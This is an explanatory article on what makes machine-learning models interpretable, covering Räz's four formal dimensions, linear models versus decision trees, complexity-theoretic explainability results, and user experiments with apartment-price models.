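# Dimensions along which the interpretability of machine-learning models varies: input size, model size, nonlinearity and interaction order

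## What does it mean for a model to be more or less interpretable?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a machine-learning model, which is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. People use these models to score borrowers, estimate medical risks and price property. Some models are short enough to write on one line, while others have billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can state in general terms how their outputs depend on their inputs. Researchers disagree about what makes one model easier to understand than another. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) traces the differences to four formal properties: the size of the input space, the size of the model, the nonlinearity allowed in single variables, and the interactions between variables.

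### Two small models

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning that starts from examples with known answers. For apartment prices, each example is a past sale, with the apartment's floor area, distance from the city centre and sale price. Floor area and distance are features, the model's input variables. During training, a computer adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters, until the predicted prices are close to the true ones by some measure of error. Developers then check the model on sales not used in training, because a model that merely reproduces old sales is of little use. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the model maps any combination of features to a predicted price. This mapping is called the predictor function, usually written f.

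A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

The X's are the features, the w's are the weights, and β is a constant starting amount, the intercept. Suppose that training on sales in some city yields, in euros,

price = 40,000 + 3,000 × (floor area in m²) − 5,000 × (distance in km)

An apartment of 60 m² that lies 5 km out then gets a predicted price of 40,000 + 180,000 − 25,000 = 195,000.

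A decision tree is a sequence of yes/no questions, each of which compares one feature with a cut-off. For the same city it might run as follows. Is the floor area more than 70 m²? If yes, the price is 320,000. If no, is the apartment more than 3 km from the centre? If yes, the price is 170,000, and otherwise 230,000. These two questions, or splits, divide all possible apartments into three regions, and every apartment in a region gets the same price. The formula is

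f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a region, cᵢ is the price in that region, and I equals 1 if the apartment lies in the region and 0 if it does not. In CART (classification and regression trees), the procedure that Räz discusses, the computer tries every feature and every cut-off that occurs in the data. It keeps the split that leaves the smallest error when each side predicts its own average price, and then repeats the search inside each side. Once the tree reaches a preset size, a pruning step removes splits that buy too little accuracy for the complexity they add.

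### The function, its workings and the world

Someone who wants to understand a model may want to understand the function it computes, its inner workings, or the part of the world it describes. For a model that predicts apartment prices, the function is the mapping from apartments to prices, the inner workings are the computation that produces each price, and the part of the world is the housing market. The same function can be computed by different workings. For example, one program might multiply the floor area by 3,000, while another looks up the product in a stored table.

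A person can understand a model's function without understanding why the relationships in it hold. *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of a linear model that predicts the value of a house from its size and its number of rooms, with a negative weight for rooms. The weight shows that, at equal size, an extra room lowers the prediction, but it doesn't show why. Buyers may prefer a few large rooms to many small ones. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a more serious case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It assigned less risk to patients who also had asthma, because these patients received more aggressive treatment. A doctor could understand this part of the function completely and still draw the dangerous conclusion that asthma protects people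 from pneumonia.

Räz uses "functional interpretability" to mean the degree to which a person understands the predictor function of a fixed, trained model as a whole. He sets aside how training produced the model and whether the model is true to the world, and he considers the inner workings only where they help a person understand the function. In *ML Interpretability* (2022), an earlier version of the same paper, Räz says more bluntly that the aim is to understand the relation between inputs and outputs, not the computations. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, also exclude the model's relation to the world from interpretability, and use "explainability" for the link between a model and scientific knowledge. But their interpretability covers both the inner workings and the input-output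 relation, whereas Räz separates them.

Räz gives two reasons for his choice. First, supervised learning exists to make predictions, so understanding a model requires knowing, to some extent, what it predicts. Räz argues that this knowledge is necessary, though not sufficient, for full understanding, since anyone who asks why a model behaves in a certain way must already know that it does. The second reason is practical. Developers, users, policymakers and the people a model is used to make decisions about all have a stake in what it predicts, and nobody can challenge a prediction without knowing what it is.

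Functional interpretability is global, meaning that it concerns the behaviour of f over all inputs. Most methods of explainable AI are local and explain one prediction at a time. *Scope of Interpretability* illustrates the difference with an apartment of 100 m². Price may follow a complicated curve over the whole range of sizes but be nearly linear between 90 and 110 m². An explanation based on a straight line fitted to that range can be accurate for this apartment but badly wrong for a 25 m² studio. Räz holds that understanding the whole function is preferable to local explanations if other things, above all accuracy, are equal.

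This somewhat weakens his practical reason. A person who contests a single refused loan needs to know what led to that refusal, and a good local explanation might serve her just as well. It would be less useful to a regulator who must answer for every decision the model will make. His case rests mostly on the argument that understanding why presupposes understanding what, which doesn't depend on who is asking.

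### Grasping a function

If interpretability is a degree of understanding, we need a criterion for understanding. Räz calls the ability involved "grasping", a term from philosophy, but he recognizes that this term also needs explaining. He therefore looks for things that a person who grasps a function can do.

One is to predict how a change in the inputs changes the output, a criterion he takes from Kuorikoski and Ylikoski. With the linear model above, ten extra square metres add 30,000 to the price of any apartment. With the tree, the effect depends on the starting point. At 5 km from the centre, going from 50 to 60 m² does not change the price, while going from 65 to 75 m² raises it from 170,000 to 320,000.

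A person can also reason qualitatively, without calculating, often from a picture. De Regt and Dieks proposed this as a mark of an intelligible theory. A plot of the linear model against floor area is a rising straight line, so a person can see at a glance that there is no size beyond which the model predicts lower prices for larger apartments. Similarly, as Gambhir and colleagues point out, someone who knows the form of Newton's law of gravity can predict closed orbits without knowing the value of the gravitational constant.

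Räz adds another way of grasping a model, which he finds neglected in the literature: reading its algebraic form. No term in the linear formula contains both floor area and distance, so a reader can see from the notation alone that an extra square metre is worth the same in the centre as in the suburbs. The formula can still be read this way with five or six features, when nobody can draw the whole function.

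Judging interpretability by a function's form makes the degree of interpretability depend on how the function is written down, although the notion is supposed to concern only the function itself. For example, the linear model at a fixed distance of 5 km can be written as a table with one row for every whole square metre from 20 to 200. The 181 rows agree with the formula at every listed area, but a reader can see the constant 3,000 at once in the formula and has to find it by subtraction in the table. Räz accepts this dependence for trees, whose interpretability he ties closely to their representation.

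Räz requires that grasping be something people can teach, acquire and verify in one another, so a feeling of understanding is not enough. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) warns that people perceive a model as more interpretable when they feel they could code it by hand, even though they may not truly understand it. A fair test should therefore measure whether people can predict the model's outputs, not how confident they are. The results may still differ from person to person, and *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) defines interpretability as a matter of degree for a given person on a given task. This definition is compatible with Räz's requirement, since we can check whether a particular person can predict an output. But it means that formal properties of models, such as Räz's four, can rank models only for one person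 at a time, or for some group of people on average.

### Lipton's three notions

Räz chose a single, narrow target, which addresses a complaint Lipton made in 2016. Lipton found that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that they meant different things by the word. He distinguished three notions of transparency, his term for understanding how a model works.

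A model is simulatable, in the strictest sense, if a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". More concretely, she must be able to take the inputs and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton noted that this can refer to the size of the model or to the computation needed for one prediction. A tree in which every path has ten questions has 1,024 end regions, far too many to hold in mind, but a person needs only ten answers to estimate the price of any one apartment. Lipton also conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, though the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. He concluded that neither linear models nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

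A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with anonymous or heavily engineered features is not decomposable, however short it is. Lipton was somewhat wary of the notion because the weight linking vaccination to flu risk, for example, can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency. Räz accepts this point but treats it as a matter of how the model relates to the world, since once the features are fixed, the weight describes the function correctly whatever its sign.

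Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution. For deep neural networks, Lipton wrote, nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem.

Later papers use these terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions don't imply that, because a person can multiply two anonymous features by their weights without knowing what the features stand for. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, which matches Lipton's definition, but it applies "algorithmic transparency" to the process that leads from input to output, whereas Lipton applied it to training.

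Simulatability comes closest to functional interpretability, and most experiments with people measure something like it. But the two differ because someone with a calculator could work out the price of one apartment after another from a formula with 300 terms without ever understanding how price depends on any of the apartments' features.

### Why a matter of degree

Räz's argument that interpretability comes in degrees starts from the decision tree. A tree with no splits predicts the same price for every apartment, and no function is easier to understand. Each new split turns one region into two, so a tree with k splits has k + 1 regions. If nothing limits its growth, the tree can fit any finite set of data perfectly. With 5,000 sales it may end up with 5,000 regions, one per sale, and a person has almost no hope of understanding it. Everyone agrees that only small trees are interpretable.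 But a yes/no concept of interpretability requires a cutoff for "small", and any cutoff looks arbitrary, because a person who can follow a tree with 17 splits can also follow one with 18. A graded concept avoids this problem because it lets interpretability decrease gradually as the tree grows.

"Interpretable" can be a useful yes/no term without a precise boundary, just as "tall" is useful even though nobody can name the height at which a person becomes tall. But a definition was supposed to supply that boundary, and a yes/no term also doesn't capture the fact that a tree with 5 splits is easier to understand than a tree with 15 when both count as small. Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating objectual understanding*, shows how to combine the two ways of speaking. Understanding comes in degrees, and people say outright that someone "understands" when the degree passes a threshold that depends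 on context. A nurse who must apply a tree in a minute and an auditor who has a week would set that threshold at different tree sizes. Räz also leaves room for thresholds, although a general threshold would require a single score for interpretability, and he doubts that such a score exists.

Only one thing seems to change as the tree grows, but models usually differ in several respects at once. Räz separates four of them, which he drew from linear models, decision trees and two more flexible families. He analysed formulas and pictures and ran no experiments, so his claims remain open to testing on people. Interpretability tends to fall as a model takes more features (input size) and as the model itself grows, through more weights in a linear model or more splits in a tree (model size). It also tends to fall as a single feature's effect departs further from a straight line (one-variable nonlinearity),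 as when an extra square metre adds more to the price of a studio than to that of a mansion. Finally, it tends to fall as interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, involve more features at once or take more complicated forms.

These dimensions predate Räz's paper. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) already listed linearity as an aid to understanding, and it grouped a low number of features and a low number of interactions under "non-complexity". Separating these two matters even for the toy tree above, which has only two features and two splits but still contains an interaction, because distance from the centre affects the price only of apartments of 70 m² or less.

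## Are linear models and decision trees interpretable for the same reason?

Machine-learning researchers commonly count linear models and small decision trees among the easiest models to understand. Räz looked for a single property that makes both interpretable and found almost nothing. He concluded that people understand the two in different ways, which he calls the linear paradigm and the tree paradigm. Results from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, support this division, although they don't measure human understanding.

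### Form and partition

A person can understand a linear model through the form of its function, because the separate terms let her consider floor area and distance one at a time. She can also learn the whole function from its behaviour at a single point. Suppose one apartment has a predicted price of 195,000, an extra square metre adds 3,000 and an extra kilometre subtracts 5,000. These three numbers determine the predicted price of every other apartment. Räz calls this local-to-global inference. It works because linear functions, and only linear functions, have the same slope everywhere.

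The inference works only if she already knows that the model is linear, because many curved functions give the same price and the same slopes at that apartment but differ from the linear model elsewhere. Local experiments alone are therefore not enough to understand a linear model.

A person understands a decision tree through its partition, the division of all possible inputs into regions. In the toy tree, she first has to see how the splits divide up the apartments and then learn the price predicted in each region. If she knows only that the tree predicts 320,000 for apartments of more than 70 m², she can't tell what it predicts for smaller ones. Räz calls this understanding top-down because it starts with the whole partition and proceeds to the values. A person can understand a linear model bottom-up, from one point to the whole.

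Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, whose textbook Räz follows, observe that an arbitrary division of the inputs into rectangles could be complicated to describe. In a tree, every region has a simple description, which is the list of answers on the path to it. A drawing of a tree shows the partition and stays readable with ten features if there are only a few splits, whereas a plot of a linear model shows the function itself and can't be drawn for more than two features.

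The same textbook suggests that trees are popular in medicine because a sequence of questions resembles how a doctor thinks. Räz sets this point aside because it concerns the model's workings.

He also sees a difference in how the two kinds of model become simple. Someone has to limit a tree's size, which makes it somewhat less accurate. He writes that linear models intrinsically do not overfit, meaning that they do not fit the accidents of the training data. This claim is too strong, because a linear model with as many features as there are past sales can usually match every sale exactly, just as an unlimited tree can. Linear models with few features don't overfit much, but neither do small trees.

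### The search for a shared mathematical property

Räz rejects linearity, continuity, smoothness and monotonicity as properties of the predictor function that could define high interpretability for both linear models and decision trees, because small trees in general lack all four. In the toy tree, the predicted price is constant up to 70 m² and then jumps to 320,000, so the function is not linear. It is also discontinuous at the jump, where it has no slope, so it is not smooth either.

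A monotone function never reverses direction as a feature grows. The toy tree happens to be monotone, since the price never falls with floor area and never rises with distance from the centre. But if we replace 320,000 with 200,000, extra floor area can lower the price near the centre and raise it further out. The new tree is no harder to follow than the old one. Selbst and Barocas had discussed how far "inscrutable" models lack these properties, and Räz infers from the trees that a model can be a little inscrutable in this sense and still be understood.

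Only constant functions belong to both families. A linear function with a non-zero weight for floor area predicts a different price at every floor area, so it takes infinitely many values, while a tree has finitely many regions and therefore finitely many values. Räz calls constant functions maximally interpretable, but a definition that covered only them would exclude every model that anyone uses.

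A property missing from his list, the number of flat or evenly sloping pieces in a model, fits both families better. A linear model has one piece and a tree with k splits has k + 1, so linear models and small trees both have few. But this measure would rate a linear model with 300 features as highly as one with a single feature, and it ignores how hard it is to describe the boundaries between pieces. The number of pieces can therefore be only part of an account of interpretability. Even MARS, a family of models that mixes the two paradigms, has separate measures of simplicity for each.

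### One function in two forms

Räz restricted his analysis to continuous features and numerical outputs, and named discrete features and classification as gaps to fill. With yes/no features, a tree can express any function, so we can write any linear model's function as a tree too and compare the lengths of the two forms.

Take a majority vote among n yes/no features, where n is odd. The output is yes if more than half of the features are yes. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let m = (n + 1)/2 be the smallest possible majority. As a linear model with a threshold, the rule is to output yes if

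X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ ≥ m

A linear model represents this function with n equal weights and one threshold. A decision tree for the same function needs 2 × C(n, m) leaves, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the n features.

The tree can't have fewer leaves, because each input with exactly m yes values needs its own. Such an input ends in a leaf that predicts yes, and the path to that leaf must test all m features that are yes. If the path left one out, we could switch that feature to no and the input would stay in the same leaf, even though yes would have lost its majority. If two different inputs with exactly m yes values shared a leaf, its path would have to test the yes features of both. The path would then contain more than m yes answers, and neither input has that many. There are C(n, m) such inputs, so the tree needs C(n, m) leaves that predict yes. The same argument with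 yes and no exchanged gives another C(n, m) leaves that predict no.

A tree reaches this minimum if each path ends as soon as one side has m votes. Every yes leaf then has exactly m yes answers on its path. If we set the remaining features to no, we get one of the C(n, m) inputs above, and a different one for each leaf. The tree has 2 × C(5, 3) = 20 leaves with 5 features, 2 × C(11, 6) = 924 with 11, and 705,432 with 21. The linear form has 5, 11 and 21 weights in these cases.

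Other functions are easier to represent with a tree. Suppose a flat suits a buyer if it is on the ground floor and has a garden, or on an upper floor and has a lift. A tree for this rule has four leaves: it splits first on the floor, then on the garden for ground-floor flats and on the lift for upper-floor flats. No choice of weights and threshold lets a linear model reproduce the rule. A ground-floor flat with only a garden and an upper-floor flat with only a lift are both suitable. Swapping the garden and the lift makes both flats unsuitable, but the pair's total score stays the same under any weights because it still contains one ground-floor flat, one garden and one lift. The rule would require the suitable pair to total at least twice the threshold and the unsuitable pair to total less than that.

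These examples illustrate Räz's division. The linear form is short when many features each contribute a little, while a tree is short when one feature determines which others matter. No tree with fewer than 924 leaves computes the majority vote, so the tree's size is not due to careless training.

### Ranking models by the cost of explaining them

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed a formal way to compare the interpretability of classes of models. They counted a class as more interpretable if answering questions about its models' predictions takes less computation. They wanted to see whether common beliefs, such as the belief that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks, have a counterpart in complexity theory.

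All their models take yes/no features and give a yes/no output. The first class is perceptrons, which are linear models with a threshold, like the formula for the majority vote. The second is free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches may merge again and no path may contain the same feature twice. In the majority vote among 11 features, merging reduces 923 questions to 36, because all paths with the same number of yes and no answers so far can continue from the same point. The third class is multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and units before the final layer replace negative results with zero.

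The majority vote illustrates the three main questions, which Barceló and colleagues call explainability queries. Suppose 8 of 11 features are yes, so the prediction is yes.

- *Minimum change required*: what is the smallest number of features that must change to reverse the prediction? Here it is three.
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: what is the smallest set of features whose values settle the prediction, whatever the other features are? Here it is any six of the yes features.
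- *Counting completions*: if we know only some of the features, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to yes? If we know four yes values, 120 of the 128 ways do.

The definition ranks classes of models relative to one query. A class C₁ is strictly more c-interpretable (the "c" stands for complexity) than a class C₂ if the query is in complexity class K₁ for models in C₁ and K₂-hard for models in C₂, where K₁ is strictly smaller than K₂.

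A computer can solve a polynomial-time problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, it can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows how to find one in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe it is impossible. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample, but finding one may take much longer. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably remain hard even for a machine that solved NP problems instantly. #P-complete problems require counting solutions, and computer scientists believe they are harder still. The results also include a fourth query, which checks whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason.

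| Query | Free binary decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every query is easier to answer for decision diagrams than for neural networks. The same is true of perceptrons, except on counting, where perceptrons and neural networks are in the same complexity class. Neither diagrams nor perceptrons are easier overall, because each is easier on one query and they tie on the other two.

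The column for diagrams also holds for plain decision trees. Every tree is a diagram, so the polynomial results carry over, and Barceló and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for trees. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of finding, in a network of points and one-way arrows without loops, the smallest set of points such that every other point has an arrow from one of them. They turn any such network into a decision tree in which the smallest sufficient reason for one particular input gives the answer.

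The reasons for the split closely match the two paradigms. In a perceptron, each feature pushes the score towards or away from the current prediction by an amount that doesn't depend on the other features. A computer can sort the features by this amount and take them from the top until they settle the prediction. In a tree, the path to a leaf always gives a sufficient reason, but a smaller one may exist, and it may include features that are not on the path. For a ground-floor flat with both a garden and a lift, the path contains the floor and the garden, but the garden and the lift together also settle the answer.

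Counting the inputs that a tree classifies as yes is easy because its leaves do not overlap, so a computer can add up the number of inputs in each yes leaf. For a perceptron with unequal weights, the computer has to count how many combinations of weights reach the threshold, which is as hard as counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit. The efficient method for perceptrons therefore relies on the separate terms of the function, while the one for trees relies on the partition.

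The perceptron's disadvantage at counting is smaller than it appears in the table. Barceló and colleagues show that counting takes polynomial time if the weights are small whole numbers, and that for any weights a computer can approximate the count as closely as desired in polynomial time. Neither result holds for neural networks under standard assumptions. The decision tree's advantage at counting is also limited, because the time is polynomial in the size of the tree, which can be very large. The smallest tree for a majority vote among 41 features has more than 500 billion leaves, so a method that visits every leaf is of little use.

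### Shallow and deep networks

The standard complexity classes don't separate shallow neural networks from deep ones, because the hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterized complexity, which assumes that one quantity in a problem is small, here the number of features that may change. Some NP-complete problems become manageable when the chosen quantity is small, and researchers sort those that remain difficult into hierarchies.

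For networks with 3t + 3 layers, finding the minimum change is at least as hard as level t of one such hierarchy and no harder than level 3t + 7. Networks of 6 layers (t = 1) are therefore at level 10 or below, and networks of 36 layers (t = 11) are at level 11 or above. This makes the 6-layer networks strictly more c-interpretable, provided that the levels of the hierarchy differ, which nobody has proved. The result covers only networks whose weights have few digits relative to the number of neurons. It also doesn't settle comparisons between networks closer in depth, such as those with 6 and 12 layers, because their possible levels overlap.

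Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is "*the* right notion of interpretability". They acknowledge that most definitions refer to people, and that their ranking depends on the chosen queries and on worst-case analysis. Another difficulty is that complexity classes describe how hard queries become as models grow, whereas people can only hope to understand small models. With 10 features there are 1,024 sets of features to test, so a computer can find the smallest sufficient reason for a small tree by trying them all. The NP-completeness result is no reason to think that a person would struggle with such a tree.

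### Later results on single predictions

An exact sufficient reason can be too long to be useful. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives the example of a linear model with 1,000 yes/no features, in which the first has a weight of 1,000, the others each have a weight of 1, and the threshold is 1,250. If every feature is yes, an exact sufficient reason needs 251 features. But if each of the other features is equally likely to be yes or no, fixing only the first at yes gives the same prediction with a probability above 99.9999%. The first feature alone is therefore a probabilistic sufficient reason, which is a set of features whose values give the same prediction with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%.

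This relaxation widens the gap between linear models and trees. For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues found a polynomial-time method that returns a smallest reason for a probability very close to the chosen one. It sorts the features by how strongly they support the prediction and uses random samples to estimate how many it needs. For decision trees, they cite a proof by Kozachinskiy that no such method exists under a standard assumption, and that fast methods can return reasons many times longer than necessary. They suggest that this may make linear models easier to explain than trees. However, their method assumes yes/no features with even odds, and they concede that it already takes a lot of computation with 500 features at modest precision.

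Linear models have this kind of advantage because each feature contributes separately to the output, not because the contributions are linear. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies additive models, which replace each weight with a curve, so that the output is a sum of functions of one feature each. If every feature takes one of a short, fixed list of values, the results match those for perceptrons, whatever the shape of the curves. A computer can find the minimum change and the smallest exact sufficient reason in polynomial time, while counting is #P-complete. With continuous features, the advantage survives if the curves are splines, which consist of simple polynomial pieces. It disappears if each curve is a neural network or a collection of trees, because then even finding a curve's highest and lowest points is hard.

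Results for other models don't settle the ranking of linear models and decision trees. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) finds that some explanations take an impractical amount of computation for decision trees and related rule-based models, while others can be computed efficiently under the right conditions. Trees have the advantage when several models vote together, since *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that a computer can efficiently explain a combination of a few trees but not a combination of a few linear models.

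### Questions about the whole function

All these queries about reasons and changes concern a single prediction, whereas functional interpretability concerns the whole function. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended the comparison to global queries. A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the prediction for every input. The smallest such set contains exactly the features that can affect the model's output.

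For this query, the ranking of trees and linear models reverses.

| Smallest sufficient reason | For one prediction | For the whole function |
|---|---|---|
| Free binary decision diagrams | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Perceptrons | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptrons | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For trees, the global query is easier because it has only one minimal answer. In the majority vote among 11 features, an input with 11 yes values has 462 smallest sufficient reasons, one for each choice of six features. The only globally sufficient set contains all 11 features. A computer can find a tree's global set by comparing pairs of leaves, without searching through combinations of features.

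For perceptrons, the global query is harder because a non-zero weight doesn't guarantee that a feature matters. Take four yes/no features with weights 10, 10, 10 and 1, and a threshold of 20. The output is yes if at least two of the first three features are yes and no otherwise, so the fourth never matters. If the threshold is 21 instead, the output depends on the fourth feature whenever exactly two of the others are yes. Finding out whether a feature matters requires checking whether the other weights can add up to just short of the threshold. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is hard in general but easy when the weights are small whole numbers.

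Bassan and colleagues compared five global queries. Four are easier to answer for diagrams than for perceptrons, and the two models tie on the fifth. On three queries, perceptrons fall into the same complexity class as neural networks, even though they have a clear advantage when the query is about a single prediction or a given set of features. So for these global queries, complexity theory doesn't support the belief that linear classifiers are more interpretable than neural networks.

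This difficulty doesn't arise for the linear models that Räz had in mind, because it comes from the threshold, which hides small contributions. The formula for apartment prices has no threshold, so every feature with a non-zero weight changes the price, and a reader can see at a glance which features matter. Bassan and colleagues' 2025 work on additive models describes a related contrast for Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. If each feature has a short list of possible values, a computer can calculate Shapley values in polynomial time for additive models that output a number, but the problem is #P-complete for additive models that output a class.

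Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, combined the global and the probabilistic versions. They looked for sets of features that preserve the prediction with at least a chosen probability, averaged over all inputs, and that fall below it if any feature is removed. For decision trees, finding such a set takes polynomial time, whereas finding the equivalent set for a single prediction is NP-hard. This is because learning another feature can make a single prediction less certain, as when a no vote comes in against a yes majority, but it never reduces certainty on average over all inputs. An algorithm can therefore find a global set by starting with all the features and discarding them one by one.

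If a fixed set of data is used in place of all possible inputs, the same method works in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, so trees lose their advantage over networks on this query. But someone who knows which features a large network mostly depends on is still far from understanding how its output varies with them. Being able to compute an explanation quickly is therefore weak evidence that anyone can understand the function.

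## Is a model harder to understand when it has more inputs?

Räz holds that interpretability generally falls as the input space grows. Whether he is right depends on what we count as the size of the input space. We could count all the available features or only those the model uses. For example, a property website may store 200 features for each apartment, while a pricing model uses only five of them. We could also count the possible inputs, which are the combinations of values that the features can take.

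Each extra yes/no feature doubles the number of possible inputs, so 10 features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs, and 100 features allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A computer that evaluated a billion inputs per second would need about 40 trillion years to evaluate them all, so nobody can learn a function of 100 such features case by case.

But the number of possible inputs is, on its own, a poor guide to how hard a model is to understand. Two features with 1,000 possible values each allow a million inputs, while ten yes/no features allow only 1,024. Yet a linear formula with the two features is far easier to understand than a rule that gives an arbitrary answer for each of the 1,024 combinations. The difficulty depends on how much a reader can infer about inputs she has not seen. If a function of 100 yes/no features follows no pattern, its full description is a table with about 10³⁰ rows, whereas a linear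 model with the same features needs only 101 numbers. Each extra feature doubles the number of rows in the table but adds only one weight to the linear model.

### Pictures and formulas

A graph of a whole function needs one dimension for each input and one more for the output. With one input, the graph is a curve. With two, it is a surface, which we can draw in perspective or as a map with contour lines. With three, it would need four dimensions. We could draw a separate surface for each of, say, five values of the third input, but every further input multiplies the number of drawings by five, so a function of eight inputs would take 15,625 drawings.

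Räz accepts this limit but finds it implausible that it makes linear models with more than two features "fully non-interpretable". A reader who can't visualize a linear function of 100 features can still read its formula, just as with two features.

Lipton objected that linear models with many features are hard to calculate with and hard to survey as a whole. Räz concedes this but replies that it is true of every kind of model, not just linear ones. He thinks a reader's grasp of a model is a matter of degree. It weakens as features are added, and she may lose it altogether beyond some number.

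Adding features to a model weakens some of a person's abilities to predict its behavior more than others. She can predict the effect of changing one feature in a linear model from that feature's weight alone, no matter how many features there are. But to predict the output, she has to multiply every feature by its weight and add up the results. An experiment that asks people to predict outputs will therefore show a larger effect of the number of features than one that asks them to predict the effects of changes.

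### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the number of features in four experiments with 3,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, which means that they put their hypotheses on record in advance. The participants were laypeople from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The smaller model used two features:

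price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The larger model kept these three numbers and added weights for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Both models explained 82% of the variance in prices. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, and for ordinary apartments the researchers picked only cases where both models gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

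The first experiment divided 1,250 people at random into five groups. Four groups worked with a model that had either two or eight features and either visible or hidden weights. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment, even when the model used only two. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

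The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's prediction | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
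| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers had expected, people guessed the predictions of the two-feature model with visible weights best. They did worst with the eight-feature model with visible weights, worse even than people who saw no weights. The apartments cost about $1.2 million on average, so the typical error rose from 11% of the price with two visible weights to 22% with eight. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and all prices divided by ten, gave the same order. Errors with visible weights were $12,000 for two features and $26,000 for eight, compared with $20,000 and $22,000 with hidden weights. In both experiments, the group with eight visible weights did worst of the four groups that had a model on all three measures in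 the table, which the researchers had not predicted.

The doubling is surprising because the six extra features hardly mattered. On the ten ordinary apartments, they never changed the exact prediction by more than about $75,000 in total, and they never changed the rounded one, so a participant who used only bathrooms and floor area would have guessed every prediction correctly. But participants couldn't tell from the screen that the other features could be ignored. The extra weights may also have confused people, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest about the negative weight for the total number of rooms.

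Some of the error probably reflects a lack of effort more than a lack of understanding. Anyone who saw the weights could have worked out the exact answer with a calculator, but eight multiplications are more tedious than two, and participants received a flat $2.50 however well they did. A pilot for the third experiment, in which people estimated each price before they saw the model's prediction for that apartment, gives better evidence of understanding. Those with the visible two-feature model gave first estimates closer to the model's prediction than the other groups did. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the values of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot from earlier apartments.

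The experiments can't separate the effect of the number of inputs from the effect of model size, because a linear model has a weight for each feature, so the eight-feature model also had more parameters. The closest they come is with the groups who couldn't see the weights. In the first experiment, these groups also did better with two features than with eight, by $33,000. But the gap in the second experiment was only $2,000, which could be chance, and people who try to infer the hidden weights from examples have more weights to infer when there are eight features.

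A cleaner test would change the number of features without changing the number of weights. Suppose a model starts from a fixed price and adds $20,000 for each amenity a building has, from a list of eight that includes a lift and a garden. The model uses eight features, but a reader has only one weight to remember. Comparing it with a model that uses only one amenity would isolate the effect of inputs, and comparing it with one that gives each of the eight amenities a different weight would isolate the effect of parameters.

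### Following the model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference. In the first experiment, people's own estimates differed from the model's predictions by an average of $155,000 in one group and $151,000 in the other. In the second, the average difference was about $14,000 in both groups. People with the visible two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in its predictions in the first experiment, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but not in the second.

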